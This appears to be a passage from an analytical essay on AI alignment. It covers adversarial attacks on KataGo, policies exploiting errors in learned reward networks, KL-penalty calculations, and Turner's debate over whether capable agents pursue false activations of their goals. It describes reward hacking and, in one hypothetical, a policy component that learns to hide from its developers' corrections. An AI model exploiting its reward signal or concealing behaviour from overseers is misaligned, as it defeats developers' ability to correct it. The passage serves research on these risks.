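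Go is a zero-sum game, so every mistake by KataGo helped its opponent. Most environments do not reward anyone for an agent's mistakes, so we might expect fewer problems outside games. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that a program for a zero-sum game is designed mainly to resist opponents. For most other systems this is at best one of several aims, so they might be easier to fool than KataGo. Wang and colleagues also allow for the opposite possibility, that Go programs are unusually vulnerable, and suggest attacking strong programs in other games to find out.

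Wang and colleagues also froze their victim's weights. An agent that keeps learning could correct an error after making it a few times, if it received a signal that it was wrong. In KataGo's training, the rules of Go provide that signal, because they determine who won regardless of what the value head predicted. The mouse has no such signal if its own feature is its only measure of cheese. The feature is high when the mouse finishes the arrangement, so the plan counts as a success. Further learning would correct the error only if the reward came from somewhere else, such as a person who checks for cheese.

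Finally, an agent with a good goal can still act badly. Gleave and colleagues' runner fell over when its opponent lay down in odd positions, but nothing suggests that any feature in its network assigned a high value to falling. It could have had a good goal but poor control of its legs. KataGo's case is less clear, but its error can still be described as a mistake about how to win, since its estimated chance of winning drops sharply once the capture is unavoidable.

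Search may therefore affect the two kinds of error in opposite ways. The rules score any finished game correctly, so an agent that searched every line of play to the end would play perfectly, and even limited search helped KataGo somewhat. If a goal feature defines success, no later score reveals a false activation. A longer search then gives the agent more chances to find states in which the feature is high, whether or not the property it is meant to detect is present. The modest protection that search gave KataGo may therefore not carry over to an agent with a flawed goal, and more search could make that agent's errors worse.

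### A main system that trains against a helper

Gleave and colleagues' 2023 essay describes a source of pressure that the Go experiments lack. It divides AI training into a main system, which acts in the world, and a helper, another learned system (such as a reward network) that trains or checks the main one. If the helper has errors, the main system may get more reward by exploiting them than by doing its task.

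How likely this is depends on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. Its ability depends partly on computing power and partly on information. The main system might have only a rough description of how the helper works, be able to try inputs on it, as the Go adversary could with KataGo's network, or even have access to its weights. The incentive is greatest when the helper supplies the main system's training score. In that case, the main system can exploit the helper without being clever or intending to deceive. According to the essay, the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid optimisation process, such as the procedure that adjusts a network's weights.

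The essay gives the following subjective ratings.

| Use of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people judge work, for example through debates between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Supports training by imitation of examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself, for the main system to imitate | High | Low | Medium |
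| Tests or inspects the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In the method that uses copies, the helper answers a hard question by asking its copies easier ones. It has a reason to avoid questions that would make them fail. But it may know its own weaknesses well, and one bad answer can cause errors in the answers that build on it.

If a tool only inspects the main system, the system gets no direct reward for looking good to it. Developers still create some indirect pressure to look good if they use the tool to decide when to stop a training run or change its settings, much as researchers can end up fitting their methods to a test set.

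The argument seems sound for learned rewards, and the experiments with games and robots in the previous section support it. It supports weaker conclusions about an agent's own goals. If training rewards a robot arm for opening the wrong drawer, the arm's policy may learn to reach for that drawer. The policy need not contain any feature that represents Robometer's score, let alone try to increase that feature.

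### Does the problem reduce to sample efficiency?

One critic of the essay argued that for rewards learned from human feedback, the problem affects only sample efficiency, meaning how many human judgements training needs. If people keep judging the policy's latest behaviour, and that behaviour does not fool them too, updates correct each exploit soon after it appears. The reward network then only has to be right often enough about behaviour close to the current policy's, and its errors only increase the number of labels people have to supply. The critic added that larger models had so far needed fewer labels, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to reduce the number further.

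Gleave agreed with much of this. He thought that at worst, a policy trained this way would keep jumping from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. But he expected the number of labels to matter a lot. If people have to correct most exploits one by one, the number of labels might grow exponentially instead of linearly, and they might as well drop the reward network and score the policy themselves. He was also concerned about tasks that people cannot judge, because their labels would not correct anything.

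The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go are compatible with both positions. The program quickly learned to beat each attacker it trained against, and the critic's argument requires only that. But a new attacker could still beat it, and Gleave saw no reason why the corrections made during ordinary reward learning would work better than training designed to make a network robust.

They also disagreed about whether it matters that training rewards an exploit for a while before anyone corrects it. The critic expected little lasting effect. Gleave thought that training might strengthen some part of the policy that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide better instead of removing it. He suggested a precaution:

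1. Train the policy on the current reward network and have people judge the results.
2. Retrain the reward network on their judgements.
3. Return the policy to its earlier weights and train it again with the corrected reward.

The developers could repeat this until people approved of the results. The policy they kept would then never have earned reward for an exploit that people had caught. The process would probably need many more labels than the usual method, and the difference would indicate how serious the reward network's errors are.

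The critic's argument seems right for a policy that people keep checking on tasks they can judge, and it fits the Atari experiments with frozen and updated reward networks. But it depends on a steady supply of new labels, and a deployed agent may get none. If that agent's goal feature has errors that never showed up in training, the argument gives no reason to expect that the agent won't act on them.

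### What a penalty on policy change does

Developers often penalise a policy for differing from its starting version. The penalty is usually λ × KL(new policy‖starting policy), where KL is the measure of difference used for the illusory attacks and λ sets the penalty's strength. Gleave thought this penalty might be the best reason to expect reward learning to work without a robust reward network.

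The formula given earlier for training on a flawed judge describes the best policy under such a penalty, with β equal to 1/λ. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain exploit once in a million attempts, and the reward network scores the exploit g points above everything else, which all scores the same. Training multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(g/λ):

| Score advantage g | λ | How often the trained policy uses the exploit |
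|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | about 2% of attempts |
| 20 | 1 | about 99.8% of attempts |
| 20 | 2 | about 2% of attempts |

The penalty works well against rare behaviour only when the network overrates that behaviour slightly. Making an exploit a thousand times rarer in the starting policy raises the score advantage it needs by only about 7λ. Doubling the penalty restores the protection but also weakens the effect of every real improvement in the score. Developers who want a policy to do much better than its starting point therefore have a reason to relax the penalty, but the reward network's errors matter most when the penalty is weak.

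A penalty on changes in action also limits only indirectly where the agent ends up, as the one-way exit example showed. Since the penalty applies during training, it may have little effect on an agent that plans through situations it never met in training.

### Would an agent look for errors in its own goal?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a capable agent will push towards its own false activations only if developers build it with the main aim of finding plans that score as highly as possible with some grader. The grader can be a person, a network or a calculation inside the agent. An agent that wants diamonds, rather than high estimates of how many diamonds its plans will produce, does not have that aim.

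He illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. A child raised either way would at first behave in much the same way. But if her ratings had a quirk, such as being higher when the child spent time near a teacher she liked, a child who wanted high ratings would have a reason to exploit it, while one who wanted to work hard would not. Their behaviour would diverge more as they became cleverer.

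Part of the argument rests on the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the highest-rated option to be overrated. Suppose that all of an agent's plans are equally good and that its ratings contain independent, normally distributed errors. On average, it overrates the winner by 0.85 standard deviations if it compares three plans, and by about 4.9 if it compares a million. With a learned feature, the overrating could be far worse, because a large enough set of plans may include some that produce extreme errors. Turner thinks that searching over all possible plans is a poor model of real agents, which consider a few plans and choose what to think about next. For example, a person who picks the most enjoyable of five ideas for the afternoon does not search for an idea that would make them misjudge what is fun.

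An agent may also be able to foresee such plans and reject them. Suppose it could spend an hour devising a plan that would fool its own judgement about diamonds. It might rate the finished plan extremely highly. But it must first decide, using its present values, whether to spend the hour. It can predict that the hour would produce few diamonds, so it works on better ways of making them instead. Turner does not claim that such an agent is safe from mistakes or from people who set out to deceive it. KataGo's defeats fit his view quite well, since an opponent, not KataGo itself, sought out KataGo's errors.

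Critics reply that any strong optimiser of a learned value function will search for the function's errors without intending to. Suppose training left an agent with a value function that rates an imitation diamond as highly as a real one. If the agent is a good planner, its search for high value will lead it to notice that imitations are easier to make, and it will make them in enormous numbers. The developers would see this as exploiting an error, but to the agent it is an excellent way to get what it wants, so thinking about its own values gives it no reason to stop.

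As this reply shows, foresight can protect an agent from plans that would tamper with its judgement, because the agent can predict a future without diamonds and its present values reject that future. But foresight doesn't help when a plan produces imitations that those values already mistake for diamonds, because they would approve of the predicted future. Similarly, KataGo's search often fails on rings because the value head that misjudges them also scores the positions the search looks ahead to.

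Turner answers that an agent's values shape its thinking, including which plans it considers. The agent is not trying to maximise their output, so they do not have to be correct in every situation. One defender of this view added that making imitation diamonds takes different steps from making real ones. If training rewarded only the steps that led to real diamonds, the agent would have learned to think of those steps and have no particular reason to think of the others.

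The defender compared this to choosing pictures. If someone generates 10,000 pictures with a model trained on photographs of faces and keeps the five that a face classifier scores highest, they will almost certainly get faces, even though a direct search over pixels would easily fool the classifier. The comparison holds for moderate amounts of search. If the model produced a fooling picture once in a million tries, 10,000 tries would include one about 1% of the time, but three million tries would include one about 95% of the time. A more inventive model might produce them more often. Critics made a similar point about planning, arguing that an agent that can work out how to earn money by opening a print shop can probably also work out how to print counterfeit money, even if it never did so in training.

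The two sides came closest to agreement about agents that use tree search to find the action with the highest estimated value. The same defender accepted that such an agent is optimising that estimate. KataGo works in much this way, so it is a fair example of the kind of agent the critics have in mind. The defender doubted that broadly capable agents would work like this, and the Go results cannot settle that question.

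This dispute is about an agent's motives and has little to do with which states it can reach. Turner himself is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand a system as capable as the one it grades. Whether the agent would seek a false activation matters only if environment dynamics allow some, but then it matters a great deal. Researchers could test this with the block-pushing mouse. They would train it only on real cheese, check that some arrangement of blocks activates its cheese feature more strongly than cheese does, and confirm that it can build that arrangement. If the mouse started building it without being rewarded for doing so, that would be strong evidence for the critics. If it kept going to the cheese even as it became better at planning, that would favour Turner.
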